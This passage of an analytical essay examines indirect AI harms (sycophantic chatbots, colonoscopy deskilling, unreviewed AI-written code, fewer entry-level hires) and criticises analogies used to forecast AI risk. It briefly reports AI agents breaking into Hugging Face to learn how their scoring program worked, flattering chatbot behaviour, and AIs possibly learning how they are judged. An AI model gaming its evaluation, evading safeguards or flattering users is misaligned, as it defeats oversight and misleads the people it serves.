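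In a preprint from October 2025, Myra Cheng of Stanford and her colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a flattering AI model or a more candid one. Those who got flattery became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated the model's answers more highly. If this is typical, users reward answers that do this kind of harm with higher ratings.

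Later that month OpenAI published estimates of how many users were in distress. In a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these are roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates do not establish that ChatGPT made anyone ill. About one American adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so a service with that many users would have many suicidal ones even if it had no effect on them. To measure an effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use ChatGPT, or who used different versions.

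Several families have sued OpenAI. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy who had killed himself alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o to be agreeable and to keep people talking. Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November. OpenAI denied responsibility for the boy's death. He died two weeks before the April update, so his parents' case concerns the earlier version, which OpenAI later restored as the less sycophantic of the two.

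### Doctors with the software switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Across 20 randomised trials, doctors using the software found at least one adenoma in about 8 more patients out of every 100. Hardly anyone had tested how doctors performed without the software after using it, although a European medical society had warned in 2019 that they might lose skill.

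Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced AI assistance in late 2021. During a trial there, doctors used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients. In three months afterwards, on days without it, they found them in 22.4% of 648. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648.

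Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the result was a surprise and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the software, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune.

Other explanations are possible. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The patients may also have differed. The later group was slightly younger, but it included more men, who tend to have more adenomas, and the result held when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

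The results with the software switched on are also hard to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas and the software helped a little, or the doctors may have become less attentive and the software only partly made up for it.

Detection fell by 15 percentage points among the five female doctors but by only 3 among the fourteen men. This difference could easily be chance, since one or two people can greatly affect the result in a group that small. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the adenomas the doctors missed were probably mostly less dangerous.

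Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. The doctors worked first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. Pedersen and colleagues counted patients in whom the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| | Before | With software | After |
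|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse afterwards, so the predicted lasting loss of skill did not appear, although the study could have missed a small one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a fall of much more than five points but not a fall of three.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors used the software on some days and not on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using the software. If so, the main risk for a hospital is a system breakdown, which gives its doctors no time to readjust.

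Other evidence is limited. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with the software did better later, but it included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

Even a temporary effect would matter for judging the software. In the later months in Poland, detection was 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, but both rates were lower than in the earlier months. Trials in which the same doctors work both with and without the software may therefore exaggerate how much it helps.

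### More code than people can check

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program. AI tools have made changes much quicker to write, but somebody still has to check them.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, but the number of people reviewing changes had not kept up:

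| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes a person commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Changes an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes made before, there were now 310. The number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, even though reviewers commented on more changes than before, about 65 compared with 39.

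So far, this company has not seen the expected rise in bad code getting through. Reversals of earlier changes fell slightly as a share of all changes, although each developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals as before. Developers were no more likely to follow a change written by AI with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude, and He et al. point out that they miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company may also have been lucky or well run, and most of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended.

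Reviews are also often missing in open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and usually offer to improve. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted changes from contributors who were not responsible for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members of the project, though ideally they would get more.

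*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a reason for caution about blaming AI for lower rates of human review. In open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with it. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may mostly reflect the habits of a few very active people. The contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" had a review rate below 30%, but their rate was only about 50% before AI agents were in use.

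### Why so little of it ships

The amount of finished software has grown much less than the amount of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Those who adopted every kind of AI tool, including agents that work on their own, recorded 180% more code changes. They worked on 50% more projects but put out only 30% more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

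Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human work. The model has a number for how easily one can replace the other, called the elasticity of substitution, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If X is the amount of code, H is the human work of checking and finishing it, and both matter equally, a single stage produces

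Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With X and H both at 1, output is 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, output rises by only 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by just 26%, because people still have to do the rest. (The equal weights are only for illustration.)

Demirer and colleagues examined four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in some of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not increase, and more of the new apps had almost no users. This is mainly a smaller benefit than expected rather than a harm, unless other people have to deal with the surplus apps.

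Volunteers who maintain open-source software often have to check AI-generated reports of security flaws that don't exist. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. For several years his project paid people who reported security flaws. In July 2025 he wrote that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI "slop", which looked plausible but described nonexistent flaws, and that only about 5% of all reports had turned out to be genuine. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, so one that took a minute to generate could waste up to twelve hours of their combined time. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

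AI also helped the same volunteers in 2025, when a researcher using AI tools sent curl a long list of possible faults that led to dozens of fixes. The list was useful because he knew enough to use the tools well. People who knew less could now produce a convincing report without being able to tell whether it was true, and they left the checking to Stenberg's team.

### Who gets the blame

In 2000 David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with machines, described what often happens when an organisation introduces a powerful technology whose workings its staff cannot see. The technology lets people do more, so others expect more of them. It also creates complications, which people handle with workarounds, so from a distance everything seems to run smoothly. Eventually something happens that the workarounds do not cover, and people reviewing it afterwards blame human error.

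Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, applied this pattern to software companies. In one of his examples, programmers develop private rules about which parts of AI-written code to distrust, but their managers never hear of these rules. As the amount of code grows, the programmers start to skim. A security flaw gets through, and people decide the programmer should have caught it. In another example, an engineer dealing with an outage trusts an AI summary that leaves out the one unusual detail that mattered.

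Allspaw invented these examples to see whether the pattern was plausible, so they are not evidence that it is common. The company that He and colleagues studied fits the first part of the pattern well. Management set a higher target, and reviewers coped by approving many more changes without comment. Management was tracking changes per engineer, which did not reflect this change in reviewing. The accident in the pattern has not appeared in the study's data, and the pattern does not specify when it should. This makes the pattern hard to disprove, like Perrow's theory of normal accidents. It is more useful for deciding what to check, such as whether anyone has set aside time for reviewing.

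### Young workers in exposed jobs

No test of ChatGPT before its release could have shown how it would affect hiring. The nearest equivalent came in March 2023, when researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by AI. They did not predict how many would lose their jobs.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford looked for an effect of AI on employment in the records of ADP, which runs the payroll for many American employers. In August 2025 they reported that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. In an August 2026 update they put the gap for young workers at 19% but found no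 widespread displacement of workers overall.

A 19% gap measures employment in exposed jobs relative to other jobs, not the share of these young people who lost their jobs. If employment in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 90 while employment in other jobs rises from 100 to 111, the first is 19% below the second. Most of the difference may be people firms never hired.

The gap is probably real, but its cause is uncertain. American interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic began to cut back. The decline also began when AI tools could do far less than they can now. To try to rule out such causes, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and left out technology companies, and the pattern remained.

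Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation, because most jobs that AI can help with are done at a computer and many can be done at home. Beginners learn a lot from the people sitting near them, so a firm whose staff work from home might prefer to hire people who already know the job. That would hurt young workers and spare experienced ones, just as AI is supposed to. In their 2025 study, the Stanford researchers found a similar decline in jobs that can't be done from home. This counts against remote work as the whole explanation, but the evidence is limited because few jobs highly exposed to AI have to be done in person.

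In 2025, Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard used records from about 285,000 American firms to compare those that had adopted AI with those that had not. After early 2023, firms that had advertised for people to bring AI into their work employed fewer junior staff relative to the others, mainly because they hired fewer rather than because they dismissed more. This result fits the AI explanation better than the remote-work one, although firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways.

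In Denmark, however, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours larger than about 1% up to the end of 2024. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. An average across workers of all ages could hide a loss among people looking for their first job, and Danish firms may not behave like American ones. AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans in some jobs, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. If gradual disempowerment is under way, entry-level hiring is one of the first places it should appear.

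### How soon anyone noticed

The harms took very different lengths of time to come to light:

| | Time until somebody noticed | What people could measure | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering chatbot | days | complaints and ratings, but not later harm | users and people close to them |
| Lost skill in colonoscopy | over three years | how often doctors find adenomas | patients |
| Unchecked code | months | reviews and reversals, but few defects | reviewers, and perhaps users later |
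| Fewer young workers | nearly three years | employment, but not its cause | people whom firms do not hire |

The flattery was discovered quickly because the people exposed to it could see it and complain to the company responsible, which could undo the change in a day. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma has no way of knowing. The Polish data ended in March 2022 and the study came out in August 2025, so hospitals were adopting the software for more than three years without this warning. Young people notice when nobody hires them, but they can't tell whether AI is the reason, and there is no company they could usefully complain to.

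Responses tended to come faster when the people who felt a harm could recognise it and reach someone able to act, regardless of how serious it was. Reviewers at the software company could do both, yet He and colleagues found that the company mostly responded by handing reviews to AI. This kept its output up, and the executive who set the target was probably little affected if a reviewer was overloaded or a flaw reached a customer.

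These cases are also not a fair sample of AI's indirect effects. Researchers could find them because somebody was already counting adenomas, code reviews and payslips for another purpose. Nobody routinely records other possible effects, such as regret among people who asked a chatbot rather than a friend for advice about their marriage.

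## Comparing AI with earlier technologies: where the comparison misleads

Where useful records don't exist, people who want to know what AI will do often compare it with an older technology, such as the atom bomb, electricity or Facebook. These comparisons can help people think of hazards, but the choice of technology usually determines much of the answer, and the person choosing may not notice.

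### How an analogy carries a conclusion

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a collection of comparisons for explaining AI, describes the argument's form: B leads to C, A is similar enough to B in the relevant ways, so A leads to C. For example, governments regulate cigarettes, which may do more harm than good, so they should also regulate AI if it may do more harm than good. Whether such an argument holds depends almost entirely on which similarities are relevant.

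In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an answer, which she called structure-mapping. One of her examples compares an atom with the solar system. The sun is hot and yellow, but nobody concludes that the nucleus of an atom is yellow. People carry over relations instead: the centre is heavier than the things around it, it attracts them, and they go round it as a result. Gentner argued that people prefer relations that hang together, especially as causes and effects, to isolated facts. (Electrons don't actually orbit like planets, so an analogy can have a good structure and still be wrong.)

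Ozone chemistry is a more successful example. In 1970 Paul Crutzen described how nitric oxide destroys ozone:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

If you replace nitric oxide with chlorine, these become the two steps that Molina and Rowland proposed in 1974. The causal steps match even though much of the nitric oxide comes originally from bacteria in soil and much of the chlorine came from spray cans. Chemists could check each step separately.

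However, surface similarities more readily remind people of earlier cases. In a 1993 study by Gentner, Mary Jo Rattermann and Kenneth Forbus, people read some stories and later read new ones. The new stories mostly reminded them of old ones with similar characters, even though they judged stories with the same causal structure to be better matches. The first technology that AI brings to mind may therefore be a poor guide to AI's hazards.

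### The reference class fixes the estimate

A minister could calculate correctly and still get very different estimates of how likely a warning about AI is to be right, depending on her reference class, the set of past cases she uses. The fourteen hazards in the European Environment Agency's first volume would give her 100%, because every warning was right. The 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and his colleagues examined would give her 32%, because they classified 28 of the risks as real. A list of technology panics might give her a figure near zero.

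A forecaster could compare AI with a class of technologies that resemble it more closely, but that class would have fewer members. The class of "new technologies" is large because it includes things as unlike AI as the zip and the ballpoint pen. If she narrows it to "machines that write computer programs and act on their own", only AI is left, and she has no other cases from which to predict its outcome.

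The estimate also depends on who describes the past cases. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, lists seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that none was a true singularity, because institutions absorbed them all. One was the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. By some estimates, about nine-tenths of the people in the Americas had died by 1600. European states absorbed the change, but the Aztec and Inca states fell.

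### One question, three answers

Suppose a government asks how it will find out that AI agents are doing serious harm, and whether it will still have time to act. The answers below are illustrative and do not come from the writers discussed here.

An official who compares AI to nuclear weapons will expect to learn of any harm within seconds, when it is too late for the victims. She will therefore concentrate on prevention, such as guarding materials, watching rival states and setting up a hotline. She will probably overlook gradual harms, such as doctors losing skills as they rely on AI. She may even miss direct harm, as nuclear planners did when they left fire out of their damage estimates after testing some two hundred bombs.

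Comparing AI with electricity draws attention to accidents and dependence, but misses the risk that AI agents may look for ways around safeguards, as an electric current does not. Engineers and insurers can study shocks and house fires one at a time and prevent them with fuses and wiring rules. Dependence is also a hazard, because a power cut can stop a city. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, however, seem to have done so to find out how their scoring program worked.

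People who compare AI with social media will expect years of argument over small average effects, with the best data inside the companies. They will look for flattery, compulsive use and changes in opinion, but may be badly prepared for an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers overnight.

These technologies differ in ways that affect the answer:

| | Nuclear weapons | Electricity | Social media | AI |
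|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed of spread** | nine countries in eighty years | about forty years to reach half of American homes | under nine years for Facebook to reach a billion users | three years for ChatGPT to reach 800 million weekly users |
| **Physical bottlenecks** | uranium or plutonium | power stations and wires | few, once people have phones | advanced chips, but copying a model is easy |
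| **Capacity to act unprompted** | none | none | programs choose posts within a feed | agents choose their own steps and can use other computers |
| **Reversibility** | none after an explosion | low, because so much depends on it | feeds can change quickly, habits less so | a company can withdraw its own model, but not copies that others hold |
| **Visibility of harm** | blast at once, cancers years later | shocks and fires at once, smoke damage slowly | slow and disputed | break-ins within days, lost skill perhaps after years |

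Speed matters because harm can accumulate while a government makes up its mind. Suppose that the number of users grows by the same amount every year until everyone who will ever use a technology does so, which takes T years. If a safety rule takes ten years to arrive, and T is at least ten, then the average eventual user has by then been exposed for

10²/(2T) years

If T is 80, roughly the pace of electricity in American homes, the answer is about seven and a half months. If T is 10, closer to social media, it is five years. An official who expects AI to spread like electricity could underestimate early exposure by a factor of eight if it spreads like social media instead. The calculation is useless for nuclear weapons, because one user can be enough to cause a catastrophe.

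AI spread faster than electricity partly because the infrastructure it needed was already in place. Electricity companies had to run a wire to every house, but OpenAI could reach anyone who had a web browser. The difference in speed might disappear where organizations have to change how they work before they can use AI. A hospital that has to retrain its staff and rewrite its procedures can't adopt AI as quickly as a person can open a chatbot.

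### Fifty-five comparisons

*AI is Like…* (Matthijs Maas, Institute for Law & AI, 2023) surveys 55 analogies and descriptions that people use for AI. It groups them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, "the new electricity") or what side effects it has (a pollutant). Each analogy draws attention to different policies. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons tend to think about races between states, while those who compare it with electricity tend to think about its effects across the economy.

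The choice of comparison can affect a court case. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called these programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of the pictures they learn from. Others objected that the programs store no copies, and compared them to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. A collage sounds much more like copyright infringement than an inspection does. Researchers have recovered near-copies of a small number of training pictures from one such program, so neither comparison is quite right. A court would do better to ask how much the program stores.

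Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read a description of crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than people who read a description of it as a "virus". Most people in both groups still favoured policing, so a metaphor can influence opinions without determining them.

Maas also writes that an analogy cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for some purpose. That may be true of a metaphor used to explain AI, but a prediction that AI will take forty years to spread because electricity did can be wrong. Maas is more persuasive when he quotes the legal scholars Crootof and Ard, who warn that a handy analogy may hide differences in a technology's "second-order consequences". Lawyers often choose an analogy to settle an immediate dispute, before anyone has seen those consequences.

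Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call the habit of fitting AI into old categories an "analogy trap". They argue that officials who treat AI as a social media platform protect individual users' rights but miss effects on public debate as a whole. Officials who treat it as electricity regulate particular uses and pay too little attention to who controls the underlying models. Tests borrowed from nuclear plants and aviation depend on someone being able to specify the risks in advance. They propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, without claiming that these systems are persons or conscious.

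Their proposal is also an analogy, and it needs the same scrutiny. Like a company, an AI system can make decisions that affect many people. But a company that is fined loses money it wanted to keep, while fining an AI system that owns nothing is useless. Calling the system an actor might also make it easier for its developer to avoid blame. They also overstate the problem with using several categories at once. American authorities treat Bitcoin as property for tax and as a commodity for trading rules, which is untidy but not necessarily confused, because a tax office and a market regulator need to know different things.

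### Uranium and computer chips

The comparison with nuclear technology has the largest literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. The usual justification is that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, and could cause harm on a very large scale. Critics reply that AI is mostly software, that private companies develop it, and that people disagree about its dangers much more than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

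One proposal is to control advanced chips as governments control uranium. This has a reasonable basis, because developers need large numbers of these chips to train the most capable models, and only a few companies can make them. But Hatz reports two important differences from uranium. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would have more trouble detecting hidden ones. And once developers have trained a model, someone can copy its weights, the numbers learned in training.

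Guards can discover a theft of uranium by weighing what remains. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model and leaves the original intact. Controls on chips can slow the training of new models and limit how many copies people can run, but they can't get a stolen model back.

Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, for example by providing concepts for thinking about deterrence. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter each other from seeking a decisive lead. The comparison also helps show a weakness in this idea. A state can usually tell that a nuclear missile has hit it, but it may not know that a rival's AI project is close to success.

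In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. A country that is behind in AI might reject a treaty for the same reason, whether or not chips resemble uranium. But this is only one case, from a time when the Cold War was beginning and many other things were going wrong.

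Hatz's third use for the comparison is to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered international control of atomic energy. I would not count this as evidence that such a proposal would work, especially since the atomic proposal failed.

The comparisons people favour also change. Hatz finds that researchers moved from comparisons with the scientists of the 1940s towards ones with later treaties and safety rules, and warns that the most relevant analogy may change faster than people can study it. Making Science Public (2025) reports that AI metaphors mostly stressed wonder and usefulness in August 2024 but had shifted barely a year later.

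### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy, though over decades, and they think people can and should keep control of it as a tool.

The argument of *AI as Normal Technology* depends on separating several stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals and firms then adopt the products and eventually change how they work. A better model directly affects only the first stage. In his slides for the paper, Narayanan stresses that testing a model does not show whether products based on it are useful.

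The programmers in the last section fit the electricity comparison well, because AI tools increased the code they wrote much more than the software they released. But slow adoption does not protect against a hazard that arises before anyone adopts the system. OpenAI was still testing the agents when they attacked Hugging Face. The comparison is therefore more useful for predicting effects on jobs and productivity than for deciding how to run a dangerous test.

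Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. Someone in 2025 could accept the description and still doubt the prediction. They concede that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted electricity or computers. They also do not claim to know what lies beyond the advanced AI they describe.

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor added in their newsletter that no threshold of capability would lead to sudden impacts, and in September they published a guide to the original essay. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell liked the label "normal technology" but expected people to misinterpret it. The reviewer also pointed out that the argument against drastic measures does not apply to laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that the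 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is why it is popular, its prediction could still be correct.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

In 2024 Matthew Barnett criticised most analogies for AI risk because people use them as arguments when they are only illustrations. People often compare training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why they don't compare it to raising a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee analogy shows that a friendly-looking system might be dangerous, but not that this is likely.

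Barnett distinguishes between comparisons that explain an idea, those that give someone a mental picture, and those that offer one case from a reference class. We can use only the last kind to judge how likely something is, and only if someone has looked for all the relevant cases instead of picking a frightening one. He himself pictures AI systems that companies shape for human purposes, train on human writing and select for good behaviour.

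Training an AI seems more like breeding dogs than adopting a chimpanzee. But companies select on the behaviour they can see, and users often like flattery, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o. Dog breeders also have to judge by visible behaviour, but an AI, unlike a puppy, may be able to work out how it is being judged. The dog comparison therefore also fails at an important step, and examining that step teaches us more than debating which animal AI most resembles.

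### The Hindenburg and Hiroshima

Around February 2026, Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor of AI, warned of an AI disaster like that of the Hindenburg, the German airship that burned in 1937. According to Futurism's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, he said that the fire "destroyed global interest in airships" and that AI companies were under enormous commercial pressure to sell products they had not tested enough. A deadly software update for self-driving cars might have a similar effect on interest in AI.

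The commercial pressure is plausible, but the predicted collapse is less so. Airships were already in trouble by 1937. Britain had given up on them after a crash in 1930 killed 48 people, and the crash of an American airship in 1933 killed 73. Aeroplanes were about to replace them, and began regular passenger flights across the Atlantic in 1939. Ocean liners had no such rival when the Titanic sank in 1912, and people kept using them. An AI disaster would be more likely to end interest in AI if something else could do the same work.

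flyingpenguin's *The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, an angry blog post, objects that Wooldridge treats as one future event a harm that is already happening. This is a good objection to the image of an airship, though a little unfair to Wooldridge, who also criticised chatbots for being overconfident and too human-like. People waiting for a fireball could easily miss the equivalent of lead in children's teeth.

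The title *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) compares a possible AI disaster to Hiroshima rather than the Hindenburg. Both events were sudden shocks, but they suggest opposite predictions about what would follow. People stopped building large passenger airships after the Hindenburg burned, whereas several governments hurried to build bombs after Hiroshima. One likely reason is that the fire showed airships failed, while the bombing showed the weapon worked. If an AI system caused a disaster by being very good at breaking into computers, some governments might want such systems more.

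### What else counts as evidence

Comparisons with earlier technologies often mislead, but one might reply that we have to use them because nobody has data from the future. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is a fundamentally new concept. If so, we would seem to have no evidence about it.

But people can study a new technology directly. METR read the agents' messages, and the Polish researchers counted adenomas. People can also reason from how something works. They could calculate that a gas which stays in the air for a century will build up, even without an earlier disaster to compare it to. Similarly, whether or not AI is like electricity, reviewers with twice as much code to check will have less time for each change.

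The objection is partly right, because any prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past in some way. Barnett extends recent trends, so he is also making a comparison, since he assumes that later systems will be like present ones. But he can check that assumption every few months as new systems appear, while evidence from the invention of printing is much harder to update.

### A comparison that can fail

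A careful writer comparing AI with an earlier technology states which causal step the comparison relies on, where the two cases differ, and what observation would count against the comparison. Makrehchi makes a start with five tests of whether AI is following the pattern of earlier technologies. One is whether audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than it grows. He does not specify how much harm or over what period, so anyone using the test would have to decide both before looking at the results.

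A difference between AI and an earlier technology matters only if it affects the argument being made. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* points out that people who work with dangerous germs have established safety standards and known bodies to which they report outbreaks. This seriously weakens the argument that AI is safe because biology has been fairly safe, but it doesn't affect the narrower claim that a copied model, like an escaped virus, is hard to get back. AI also differs from germs in not being alive, but that doesn't affect either argument.

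Maas discusses a good example from the debate over whether to publish AI methods that criminals might misuse. Computer security experts often publish software flaws because this helps defenders fix them. The comparison with AI works if defenders can respond faster than attackers. A software company may be able to release a fix overnight, but no company can quickly stop people from believing a faked phone call from a relative.

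An official deciding whether a method should be published could also consider other comparisons. Open science favours publication because other scientists can find mistakes. The attempt to keep fission research secret in 1939 suggests that one group's silence achieves little if another group publishes. These comparisons suggest different answers, so she has to find out how quickly defenders could respond to this particular method and whether anyone else is about to publish it.

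Leaded petrol is a poor guide to AI if the only similarity is that rich companies sell both. The more useful similarity is that the makers of leaded petrol controlled most of the research on its harm, so the public could conclude very little from a lack of evidence. AI companies also keep many useful records to themselves, but universities and government institutes study their products too. If companies gave independent researchers proper access to those records, this comparison would no longer apply.
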